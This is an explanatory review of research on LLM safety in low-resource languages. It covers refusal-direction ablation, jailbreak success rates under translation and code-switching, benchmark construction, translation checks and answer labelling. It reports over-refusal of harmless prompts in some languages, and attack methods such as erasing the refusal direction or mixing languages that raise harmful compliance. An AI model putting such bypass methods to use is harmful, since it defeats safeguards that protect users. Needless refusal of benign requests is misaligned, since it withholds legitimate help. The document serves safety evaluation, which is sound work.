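If a model complies with harmful requests in Yoruba, the simplest explanation is that its safety training included little or no Yoruba. Another is that the model learned too little Yoruba in pretraining to recognise harmful requests. A third is that the model has one refusal mechanism for all languages, and Yoruba prompts fail to trigger it. The remedies are, respectively, more safety examples in Yoruba, more ordinary Yoruba text, and a change in how the model responds to harm it has already detected. More than one explanation can be true. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists uneven pretraining, a shortage of native-language preference data and poor transfer of safety from other languages as joint causes.

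In 2024, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues investigated whether safety data or pretraining was to blame for models being less safe in low-resource languages. In *The Language Barrier*, they started with the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, and trained it on equal amounts of safety examples that they had machine-translated into high- and low-resource languages. Their "harmful rate" is the number of harmful answers divided by the total number of harmful answers and refusals. Because it leaves out irrelevant answers, it runs higher than an attack success rate when a model often misunderstands.

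| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, five high-resource languages | Harmful rate, five low-resource languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After fine-tuning on translated safety examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

(The paper's stated improvements for high-resource languages are each 3 points larger than these rates imply, apparently because the subtraction starts from the low-resource baseline of 80.4%.)

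The base model was about equally unsafe in every language, and a gap between high- and low-resource languages appeared only once safety training began to work. Every language had received the same amount of safety data, so Shen and colleagues argued that the gap came from weak pretraining rather than a shortage of safety data. Their reinforcement learning results offer some support, because the training relied on a reward model, which is trained to pick the better of two answers. The reward model picked correctly 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages, which is about chance, so it provided no useful training signal in the latter.

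However, the quality of the data may have differed between languages even though the amounts were equal. One small translation model produced all the translated examples, and a model learns little from garbled examples, however well it knows the language. Shen and colleagues also tested the pretraining explanation more directly by repeating the fine-tuning on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in the low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in the high-resource ones. The same drop of 2.4 points in both groups suggests that the extra pretraining made the model slightly safer overall but did not narrow the gap.

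Their results also seem to conflict with those of Deng and colleagues, who sharply reduced ChatGPT's harmful answers with only 500 examples. ChatGPT was a much stronger model and may have known the languages well enough to learn from the examples, which would support the pretraining explanation. But the two groups also used different languages, translations and measures.

### Refusal directions across languages

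Shen and colleagues studied only what the models wrote. Later researchers have looked inside models for the refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that accompanies refusal. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To find the refusal direction, researchers average these lists over many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless prompts. The difference is how much each number rises or falls when a request is harmful. Researchers can then score any new prompt by how strongly its activations follow this pattern.

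The pattern helps cause refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they began to comply when the researchers erased the pattern from their activations. When the researchers added the pattern, the models refused harmless instructions.

Wang and colleagues extracted the refusal direction from English prompts and erased it while models processed prompts in 13 other languages, which raised compliance with harmful requests in all of them. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked too, raising compliance to around 90% or more in every language that the models had handled safely before. Even in Yoruba, erasing the English direction raised Gemma 2's compliance from 57% to 87%, so most of its Yoruba refusals had depended on the same pattern as its English ones. These results support the idea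 of a shared refusal mechanism that some languages often fail to trigger, but they don't show why. Wang and colleagues blamed poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which could come from weak understanding of the language.

Aziz and colleagues disagree about the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They used the same three models and extended the set of prompts to 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They then took a direction from ten high-resource languages and scored the prompts in the other languages along it. Separation, measured by AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one), was above 0.85 for most languages, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

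The models' activations usually distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones in low-resource languages. But the harmful prompts scored lower than they did in high-resource languages, and many fell short of the level at which the models tend to refuse. Aziz and colleagues tested this by changing the activations. They built a small classifier to detect harmful prompts from the activations, then added the direction for prompts classified as harmful and erased it for the rest. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language for calibration, the average difference between harmful and harmless refusal rates rose from 34 to 54.5 percentage points. Because they didn't retrain the models, the models must already have contained much of what they needed to refuse.

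This is the best evidence that failing to act on recognised harm is a large part of the problem, but it leaves some failures unexplained. For two thirds of the harmful prompts that Qwen still didn't refuse, the classifier had correctly labelled the prompt as harmful and the added direction made no difference. The choice of prompts is also a weakness, because the harmful ones come from jailbreak datasets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so the two groups differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness. A model that recognised only a few telling words in Sinhala might separate them quite well.

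*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) pairs each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same structure and length. Every pair is prepared in 18 languages, sorted into four resource tiers. Each prompt appears in four forms: a plain translation, a code-switched version, a version in a different script, and a version put through repeated machine translation. The models tested are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

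With plain translation, Llama's average attack success rate was about 8% in the top tier, but 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. In the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), a simple classifier using the models' activations could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of at least 0.85, even where the models complied. The classifier did worse in the lowest tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu it performed close to chance in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism is "intact but untriggered". The signal of harm is present in the third tier but too weak to trigger refusal, and it largely breaks down in the lowest tier.

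That breakdown in Yoruba conflicts with the findings of Aziz and colleagues, who reported separation far above chance in every language, including Yoruba. The matched pairs probably account for much of the difference, because a classifier can't use topic to separate two prompts that share most of their words. If so, Aziz and colleagues overestimated how well harm is recognised in the models' weakest languages.

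The success rates in *Minionese* should be treated with more caution than its activation measurements. Ifebi and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, provided it was in a plausible language and not too short, so a coherent answer to the wrong question counted as a jailbreak. Some of the script-conversion results also look like errors. Scottish Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet, so converting it to Latin letters should change almost nothing, yet the success rate against Qwen fell from 90% to zero.

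Swahili was an outlier in its tier, with success rates of 96% on Qwen and 95% on Aya. Ifebi and colleagues take this as a sign that resource tier is an "imperfect proxy for safety risk", but part of the explanation may be that they put Swahili in the wrong tier. *Minionese* groups Swahili with Hindi, although by share of Common Crawl Swahili is low-resource and Hindi is medium-resource. Moving Swahili down would make it look more ordinary on Qwen, but it would still stand out on Aya, where the average success rate in the lowest tier was only about 35%.

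Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are the most sceptical about a shared mechanism. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using translations that native speakers had corrected. For each model they computed the refusal direction in English, written r(English), and the corresponding difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each African language, r(language). They then asked how much of the English direction the other language recovers:

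retained share = [r(language) · r(English)] ÷ [r(English) · r(English)] × 100%

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. A language that reproduces the English pattern exactly scores 100%, an unrelated pattern scores zero, and an opposed one scores below zero. For literal Swahili translations in Llama, the score is 4.73 ÷ 17.32, or about 27%. In the paper's main results for Llama, Mistral and Qwen, no other pairing of model and language reached 10%, and several were negative. Oppong and colleagues conclude that safety training in English barely carries over to these languages.

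A retained share of 5% is hard to interpret on its own because Oppong and colleagues have no figure for a non-English language in which the models reliably refuse. German would have been a reasonable choice, since Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 3.5% of the German prompts in tests by Wang and colleagues, although Oppong and colleagues write that no suitable comparison language exists for models of this size. A low share is also compatible with good separation, because harmful prompts that score only slightly higher than harmless ones can still be easy to tell apart if the scores within each group vary even less.

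Negative shares are harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues. The share for Amharic in Llama was −7%, meaning harmful Amharic prompts scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones. The two groups used different prompts and read different layers, and Oppong and colleagues took their direction from English alone. Any of these differences could affect the results. Oppong and colleagues also warn that the models break Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the activations before safety training has any effect. Native speakers who read the answers found repetition and corrupted script, so weak understanding remains a possible cause, but it can't be the only one, since Mistral gave at least one fluent, harmful answer in Swahili.

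### Requests a model can read but doesn't refuse

A model whose activations separate harmful from harmless requests may still not understand those requests. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested understanding separately, but in well-resourced languages written in unfamiliar ways, not in low-resource languages. Requests were rewritten in Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters and digits), ITRANS (a fixed scheme for writing Hindi in Latin letters) and Leetspeak (English with digits in place of some letters).

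Bin Safi gave each of six open models a rewritten request with four similar possible meanings, and recorded which meaning the model assigned the highest probability. The model generated no text, so it had no chance to refuse. Qwen3-4B identified the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabizi requests, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When prompted normally, it refused about 5% of the Arabizi requests and 94% of the same requests in Arabic script.

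The models rarely gave harmful help instead. Bin Safi collected ordinary answers from a larger group of ten models. On average, 64% of their answers to harmful Arabizi requests were off topic, and no combination of model and rewriting produced specific, usable harmful content in more than 4.5% of answers. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations when Bin Safi had the models convert each request to its normal script and then answer the converted version. Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate on ITRANS requests rose from 34% to 86%.

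Bin Safi argues that models can work out a prompt's meaning when asked to, but often don't when they simply respond. This suggests that the models fail to use knowledge they have, rather than lack it. The evidence for a single shared mechanism is weaker. Erasing the Arabic refusal direction removed all of Gemma 2 9B's refusals in Arabizi, but erasing the English one removed only 29% of its refusals in Leetspeak, even though the model reads Leetspeak well. Bin Safi also can't rule out that choosing among four meanings uses different internal processes from answering a request. The finding may not extend to Yoruba or Twi, where a model may not know the words in any script.

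Bin Safi's results help interpret the 99% attack success rate that *Minionese* reports for Llama 3.1 8B on Hindi in Latin letters. When Bin Safi gave the same model harmful Hindi requests in ITRANS, it refused 9% of them, gave on-topic answers to about 25%, and gave off-topic or unusable answers to the remaining two thirds. Most of the successes in *Minionese* were therefore probably off-topic or unusable answers too, unless the two spellings affected the model very differently.

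These studies suggest different causes for different languages. In languages that a model knows moderately well, its activations often indicate that a request is harmful, but the model doesn't refuse. In the languages it knows least, it also understands requests poorly. A shortage of safety data could contribute in both cases, but outsiders can't check because developers don't publish the data they used. Outsiders also can't read the activations of closed models, so all this evidence comes from open models with at most 27 billion parameters.

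### Which languages to include

A single language can't represent a tier. Aziz and colleagues graded both Swahili and Sinhala as low-resource, and the models differed on which was worse:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused in Swahili | Harmful prompts refused in Sinhala |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.9% | 41.4% |

A tester who used only Swahili would find Gemma 63 points ahead of Qwen, but using only Sinhala would shrink that lead to 26 points. Three or four languages per tier would be a sensible minimum, enough to notice when one language is skewing the average. Testers should also report each language separately, with the measure and cut-offs used to grade it, so that others can regroup the results.

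Languages in a tier should also differ in script and family, so that an effect of either isn't mistaken for an effect of resource level. All five languages in the lowest tier of *Minionese* (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese) are normally written in Latin script today. The six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues chose (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) are a better example because they cover five scripts and five language families.

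High-resource languages are mostly European, so the tiers may not be comparable even if each contains a variety of languages. Comparing related languages with different resource levels can help. Indonesian and Javanese belong to the same family and share a script, so a large difference in jailbreak success between them is more likely to come from resources or safety training. Hindi and Sinhala are also related, as are Arabic and Amharic, but the languages in each pair use different scripts, which could also affect the results.

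When a developer lists a model's supported languages, safety-training coverage is worth testing separately. The tester can pair a listed language with an unlisted one of similar resource level, such as Thai (listed) and Korean (unlisted) for Llama 3.1. Yong, Ermis and colleagues observe that red-teaming mostly covers the languages developers used in fine-tuning, so other languages go unexamined even when people use the model in them.

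The test should also include high-resource languages other than English. In the results of *All Languages Matter*, which Yong, Ermis and colleagues reprint, Google's PaLM 2 scored lowest for safety in Japanese, at 70.1 out of 100, compared with 78.1 in Bengali. English should be tested too, since a few models are less safe in English than in some other languages.

Harmless prompts are worth including in every language, to check that a model refuses prompts because they are harmful. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5% of the harmful Yoruba prompts, its best result in any low-resource language. But it also refused 39.8% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between the two.

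Each additional language means more translations and answers to check, so cost will limit the number of languages. When two languages have similar resource levels and safety coverage, the better choice is the one for which the tester can find native speakers.

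## Preparing prompts in many languages

The best-known sets of harmful requests are in English, so most testers begin with one of those. They can run it through translation software, hire people to translate it, or adapt it so that names, laws and customs fit each country. They can instead use prompts that native speakers wrote in their own language. A close translation makes languages easy to compare but may not resemble anything a speaker would type. Prompts from native speakers are more realistic, but the requests can differ between languages, which makes the results harder to compare.

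| Source of prompts | Cost | Comparability across languages | Typical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine translation | Under a cent per prompt | High when the translation is right | Wrong word for slang, text left in English, refusals by the translating model |
| Human translation | Hours of skilled work per language | High | Missed slang, references that mean little locally |
| Adaptation | Translation plus local knowledge and review | Moderate | Requests that become more or less harmful |
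| Native prompts | High, and hard to scale up | Low | Topics and severity that differ between languages |

### Machine translation

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages, producing about 23,000 translations. They projected a cost of $97, less than half a cent per translation. GPT-5.1 made fewer formatting errors in a trial but would have cost about $145. Neither figure includes repairs or the trials.

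Language models sometimes refuse to translate harmful requests because of their own safety training. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, got so many refusals that they used Google Translate for their test prompts instead. Al Sahili and colleagues also saw refusals, along with malformed output and conversations with missing messages. In the two sets for which they kept repair records, 978 of 6,820 translations failed at first, and repeated attempts fixed all but four. Testers who quietly drop these failures risk losing their most harmful prompts, which would make the test milder in some languages than in others.

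Some text never gets translated. Al Sahili and colleagues found 274 items (1.2%) that had passed every formatting check although the key part was still in English. Without a separate language check, these items would have tested the model in English but counted towards its score in, say, Polish.

Estimates of how often machine translation goes wrong vary widely. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, found errors in 71% of a language model's Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. Al Sahili and colleagues used another model, Google's Gemma 3, to compare translations with their originals, and it rated 99.6% as keeping the intended meaning. The two studies used different translation models and different standards. Ning and colleagues wanted prompts that read as if a local person had written them, so they probably counted foreign-sounding wording as an error. Al Sahili and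 colleagues warn that model judges are lenient.

Machine translation may be good enough for estimating a model's average rate of harmful answers roughly. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations in MultiJail with machine translations, ChatGPT's average went from 10.19% to 11.15%. But the human translations they used as the standard also had errors.

### Human translation and the audit of MultiJail

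MultiJail required 2,835 human translations. Having people correct machine translations is cheaper. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), *All Languages Matter* machine-translated the prompts in its XSafety set, had professionals proofread them twice, and reported that over 99% of a random tenth passed inspection. Hawkins and colleagues had native speakers read all 440 of their prompts in each of eight languages and rewrite any that were inaccurate. Even at a minute per prompt, that takes more than seven hours per language.

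Deng and colleagues had a second group of native speakers check a random sample of MultiJail, aiming for a pass rate above 97%. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) later audited the full Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions. Native speakers, apparently one per language, rated all 945 pairs of English and translated prompts from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). They rated 40 pairs poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, about 11% of the pairs in total.

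The worst translation errors changed what the prompt asked for. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling them medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, but a judge given the English original but not the translation may label the answer as help with car theft or as a deflection.

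Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find so many problems in a set that native speakers had supposedly translated, but the results of the two checks may be close. The 40 worst pairs are 4% of the total, and a 97% target allows for errors in almost 3%. If the original checkers accepted clumsy but understandable translations, they would have passed most of the other 66. Ning and colleagues describe MultiJail as machine-translated, which contradicts Deng and colleagues. Some translators may have started from machine output, since "warm a car" looks like a machine's mistake, but I have seen no direct evidence.

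Even an accurately translated prompt can be less effective in another language. Zhang and colleagues selected 30 pairs that had the top translation rating but on which models had done unexpectedly badly in the target language. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. One was a Bengali request for an American politician's Social Security number, an identifier with no direct equivalent in some countries. Zhang and colleagues chose these pairs for their unusual results, so 12 in 30 is not an estimate of how common such mismatches are.

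### Adapted and native prompts in LinguaSafe

LinguaSafe tries to avoid such mismatches by combining translated, adapted and native material. It has about 45,000 entries in 12 languages, from English and Russian to Malay and Bengali. Ning and colleagues adapted English prompts in three steps:

1. Google Translate or a language model produces a first translation.
2. A language model lists the errors and scores how well the result would work as a safety test in that language.
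3. If the score is too low, a language model rewrites the prompt.

Human reviewers then correct the result and replace names, addresses, currencies and idioms with local ones. In samples of 500 prompts, the full process cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay.

The reviewers' instructions allow a prompt to become more harmful but never less. The rule guards against softening, but it may also make the adapted prompts more harmful on average than the English ones. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a similar process for building safety data, but checks for changes in either direction by keeping only examples whose label, safe or unsafe, stays the same. This check catches a harmful request that has become harmless, but not a mildly harmful one that has become severe.

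Ning and colleagues collected most of the native material for LinguaSafe from forums, social media and existing web datasets, with help from native speakers and language experts. They used two safety classifiers, one of them Meta's Llama Guard 3, to pick out the harmful content. This is a weakness because a classifier will discard any local slur or scam it doesn't recognise, and local harms are the main reason to collect native material. Forum posts also aren't requests to a chatbot. LinguaSafe partly addresses this with multiple-choice questions in which the model picks out the unsafe texts from a list, but these test whether a model recognises harm, not whether it refuses to help with it.

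Prompts that people write specifically for a safety test don't have this problem, but they are slow to produce. Aya Red-teaming, a set that people wrote with cultural differences in mind, has about 8,000 prompts in eight languages.

LinguaSafe's mixture of sources makes its languages hard to compare. Ning and colleagues don't say how many entries in each language came from each source, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the native prompts have no matching versions in other languages. On LinguaSafe's vulnerability score, which runs from 0 to 100 (lower is safer), GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English and 30.5 in Hungarian. The difference may be because GPT-4o is less safe in Hungarian or because the Hungarian prompts are harder.

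All the models were given the same Hungarian prompts, so the other models' scores can help interpret GPT-4o's gap. Qwen2.5 7B scored 26.7 in Hungarian and 27.6 in English, so the Hungarian prompts weren't harder for every model, and GPT-4o's gap is probably at least partly real. A comparison of matched prompts would be much stronger evidence. A better design would use one translated set to compare languages and a native set to look for local problems, and report the two scores separately.

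### Automatic checks of a translation

A tester who can't read Zulu can translate a Zulu prompt back into English and compare the result with the original. This is back-translation, and three common measures score the match, with 1 as a perfect score:

- BLEU counts the words and word sequences that the two texts share exactly.
- METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word, and takes word order into account.
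- BERTScore uses a language model called BERT to compare what the words mean in context, so a good paraphrase can score well.

Back-translation can hide errors. The Bengali prompt about selling medicine to children is a likely example, because the English word "drugs" covers both medicines and narcotics. Software translating the prompt back into English could easily choose "drugs", and the result would match the original perfectly. Slang that the software translates word for word can also come back intact, even though no Bengali speaker would understand the translation. A prompt that the software left in English will also get a perfect score.

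Back-translation can also make a good translation look faulty by garbling it when translating it back. Hawkins and colleagues used an open translation model, NLLB-200, to turn models' answers into English, and had people check 100 translations per language. The meaning was preserved in 99% of translations from Hindi but only 74% from Irish and Tagalog. If prompts fare about as badly as answers, about a quarter of good Irish prompts would look faulty. The check is therefore least reliable in the languages where testers most need it. Using different software to translate back, as Al Sahili and colleagues did, makes it less likely that two matching mistakes will cancel out, but it can't prevent new ones.

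COMET models are trained on human ratings to score translations. The original COMET needs a reference translation, but CometKiwi needs only the original text and its translation, so there's no need to translate the prompt back into the original language. Al Sahili and colleagues got an average CometKiwi score of 0.86 for Bengali and 0.81 for Arabic, but they warn that the scale isn't consistent between languages. The scores can therefore help find the worst Bengali translations, but they don't show that the Bengali translations are better than the Arabic ones.

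Zhang and colleagues compared four automatic measures, including COMET and CometKiwi, with the native speakers' ratings. The average correlation was 0.29 for Bengali, 0.24 for Thai and 0.09 for Chinese. They find it encouraging that the measures did no worse in Bengali than in the better-resourced languages. But all three correlations are low, partly because nearly nine in ten translations were good, which left little variation to detect. The measures can help a reviewer choose which prompts to read first, but they can't replace human review.

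Researchers can also check directly whether a translated prompt is still harmful. Al Sahili and colleagues had Gemma 3 label the English and translated prompts separately, and 6.7% of the prompts that it labeled harmful in English were labeled benign in translation. Much of that is probably noise, since Gemma's labels differed from the original ones on 11% of the English prompts. When they gave Gemma each translation alongside its original, it rated only 0.3% of the translations as milder. Bilingual readers would have to determine which figure is more accurate.

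Some testers combine methods. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports estimator scores for 650 prompts per language and native speakers' ratings for 50 of them. Fifty ratings are enough to reveal widespread problems but can easily miss rarer ones. If 4% of the translations were as bad as the worst in MultiJail, a random sample of 50 would contain two such translations on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none.

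### Keeping only the best-scoring prompts

Marx and Dunaiski used back-translation to decide which prompts to test at all. They put MultiJail and 537 multi-turn jailbreak conversations through Google Translate into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, then back into English, and scored the match with BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore. For each measure and language, they set a threshold:

threshold = mean score + one standard deviation

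The standard deviation is a measure of how widely the scores vary. The mean BLEU score in Xhosa was 0.48 and the standard deviation about 0.12, so a prompt needed more than 0.60. It also had to pass the thresholds for the other two measures. These are the means and thresholds for the conversations:

| Language | BERTScore, mean and threshold | METEOR, mean and threshold | BLEU, mean and threshold |
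| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afrikaans | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.94 | 0.67, 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.91, 0.94 | 0.79, 0.88 | 0.52, 0.64 |
| Zulu | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.78, 0.86 | 0.50, 0.61 |
| Xhosa | 0.89, 0.93 | 0.76, 0.85 | 0.48, 0.60 |

The filter left 47 single-turn prompts, about 15% of MultiJail, and 55 conversations, about 10% of the original collection. With so few single-turn prompts, one more harmful answer raises a model's rate of harmful answers by about 2 percentage points.

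The thresholds are relative, so the filter is stricter in some languages than in others. A translation with average Afrikaans scores (0.94, 0.88 and 0.67) would fail all three Afrikaans thresholds but pass all three Xhosa ones. The Xhosa prompts that passed may therefore be worse translations than many of the Afrikaans prompts that failed. Marx and Dunaiski don't say whether a prompt had to pass in all four languages. If it didn't, the set of prompts may differ between languages.

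The filter also changes what kind of request the test contains. Plain, literal wording survives round-trip translation best, particularly under BLEU, which penalises any change of words, so the filter tends to remove slang and roundabout phrasing. A model may find the remaining requests easier to recognise as harmful, which would lower the attack success rate, or easier to understand and answer, which would raise it. Running the kept and discarded prompts in English, where translation plays no part, and comparing their success rates would help show which. Marx and Dunaiski don't report this comparison.

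Whether to filter out garbled translations depends on whose experience the test should represent. A native Zulu speaker writes good Zulu, so filtering brings the test closer to that person's experience, but an attacker who relies on Google Translate gets garbled prompts too. Publishing results for both the full and filtered sets is safest.

### Harmless prompts and mixed languages

A well-translated set may still contain requests that a model ought to answer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful each of MultiJail's 315 English prompts looked from its wording alone, and it rated 45 of them (14%) benign or mostly harmless. One is a request for advice on how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing this request is unhelpful, but a refusal counts as a success in the test.

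Benign control prompts reveal this kind of mistake, as they did when Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B in Yoruba. Al Sahili and colleagues tested the same model with XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look similar. The model seemed safer in Bengali, where its answers to a separate set of harmful requests averaged 1.4 out of 100 for harmfulness, compared with 6.5 in English. But it also refused 23.7% of the safe XSTest prompts in Bengali, compared with 6.4% in English.

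LinguaSafe includes harmless prompts for the same reason, and Ning and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model scored as less vulnerable in Thai (5.9) than in English (14.0), but it was also highly prone to treating harmless Thai prompts as dangerous.

Controls need as much care in translation as harmful prompts do. A question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program is a useful control in English because it sounds violent. In a language where people would say "close" or "stop", the translated question doesn't sound violent, so it no longer works as a control. XSTest accounted for 179 of the 274 items that Al Sahili and colleagues found were still in English.

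Each of these prompts uses only one language, but many bilingual people mix languages. Hawkins and colleagues told their translating model to avoid English and the Latin alphabet altogether after a reviewer complained about English words in their Hindi training data. This instruction suits readers who know no English, but many Hindi speakers combine the two languages. Code-switched prompts test whether a model's safeguards work for people who write that way.

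Mixing languages in everyday writing differs from mixing them to confuse a model. Marx and Dunaiski cite an experiment in which researchers translated individual words of each prompt into randomly chosen languages. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 67% of the prompts and GPT-4 to 40%. People don't normally write this way, so the result is relevant to attackers but not to bilingual users.

For natural code-switching, bilingual speakers should write or at least check the prompts, because software that looks for leftover English will flag every prompt. The test should also include the same request in each language alone. If a mixed Hindi and English prompt gets a harmful answer, the tester can then see whether the Hindi version does too.

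## Labelling answers and checking the automated judge

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Igbo. It refuses 30, gives real help with 20, and answers the other 50 with deflections, meaning nonsense or advice on something else. A tester who sorts answers into safe and unsafe will report that the model was safe 80% of the time, while one who sorts them into refused and not refused will report that it failed 70% of the time. Neither would notice that half of the answers were deflections.

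Both problems have affected published results. The S-Eval judge labelled ChatGLM3-6B's irrelevant answers safe, which made the model look good in Korean. *Minionese* counted coherent answers to the wrong question as successful jailbreaks.

A third label for invalid answers helps readers only if the tester reports how often it was used. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) used GPT-4o to label answers safe, unsafe or invalid, but published only the unsafe rates. Readers therefore can't tell whether a low rate in some language came from refusals or from invalid answers.

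### Three labels in TukaBench

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels an answer refused if it explicitly declines the request, jailbroken if it gives the harmful help, and deflected if it does neither. It reports all three outcomes for each model.

The researchers tested English and seven African languages, each with more than 10 million speakers: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. They left out languages with very few resources because they couldn't be sure of finding qualified annotators, so their results may understate the problem.

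TukaBench builds on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts. It includes translations of all 200, plus a version of the harmful ones adapted to African settings. People in Nigeria also wrote 343 new harmful prompts in English, which native speakers of each language then localised. Each new prompt also has a code-switched version that mixes English with the African language, except in isiXhosa. Akinode and colleagues discarded new prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so the remaining ones are harder to refuse than a random collection would be, especially for GPT-5.2.

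The main results cover 16 models from several generations, with GPT-4.1 as the automated judge. The rates here are for five of these models, averaged over the translated, adapted and new prompts. The African figures exclude isiXhosa.

| Model | Jailbroken: English | Jailbroken: African languages | Refused: English | Refused: African languages | Deflected: English | Deflected: African languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
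| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 56.3% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Grok 4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 16 | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

GPT-3.5 mostly stopped refusing in the African languages. Its attack success rate stayed about the same as in English only because it deflected so often. If a later version understood these languages better but refused no more often, many of those deflections could become harmful answers.

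Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate fell by about 38 percentage points, almost as much as GPT-3.5's, but deflections replaced only half of the lost refusals. Harmful answers replaced the other half, so its attack success rate more than doubled. Grok 4's attack success rate fell by 14 points, and deflections account for only about half of that fall. Its refusals also rose, so Grok 4 does seem to have been somewhat safer in these languages than in English, at least by the automated judge's labels.

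Misunderstanding can't explain every deflection. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English prompts, which it could surely understand. The instructions to GPT-4.1 define a deflection as an "irrelevant, incomplete, or evasive response", so the label also covers deliberately evasive answers and answers cut short by a length limit.

### Adapted, mixed and harmless prompts

Akinode and colleagues conclude that cultural grounding makes models more vulnerable and that tests using only translated prompts underestimate the risk. The adapted prompts did draw more harmful answers than the translated ones, but they did so in English as well. The African figures here are averages over all seven languages:

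| Model | English, original | English, adapted | African languages, translated | African languages, adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 23.0% | 15.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 7.0% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0% | 17.0% | 32.1% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 19.3% | 20.3% |

For three of these four models, adaptation narrowed the gap between English and the African languages. DeepSeek's rate rose by 12 points in English and by only one point in the African languages. The adaptation must therefore have changed the requests in ways that affect models' responses in any language. For example, one original prompt is a request for a guide to cheating in online exams, while an adapted one is a question about how Ugandan schools cheat in national exams, which a journalist might reasonably ask. Developers may also have trained their models to refuse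 the JailbreakBench prompts, which have been public since 2024.

Code-switching often helped models understand the new prompts. GPT-5.2 deflected 9.3% of them in Yoruba but only 1.8% once they were partly in English. Its rate of harmful answers also fell, from 16.3% to 9.0%, so it must have refused more. Akinode and colleagues write that code-switching reliably reduces deflections, but their appendix shows that deflections rose by 21 points for Qwen 3.5 and by 24 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

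Gemini 3.1 Pro's code-switching result is the most worrying. With plain prompts in the African languages, it had the lowest attack success rate of any model. When the new prompts included some English, its deflections fell by 51 points and its rate of harmful answers rose from about 3% to 27%. Its low attack success rate had depended on it failing to answer, for whatever reason.

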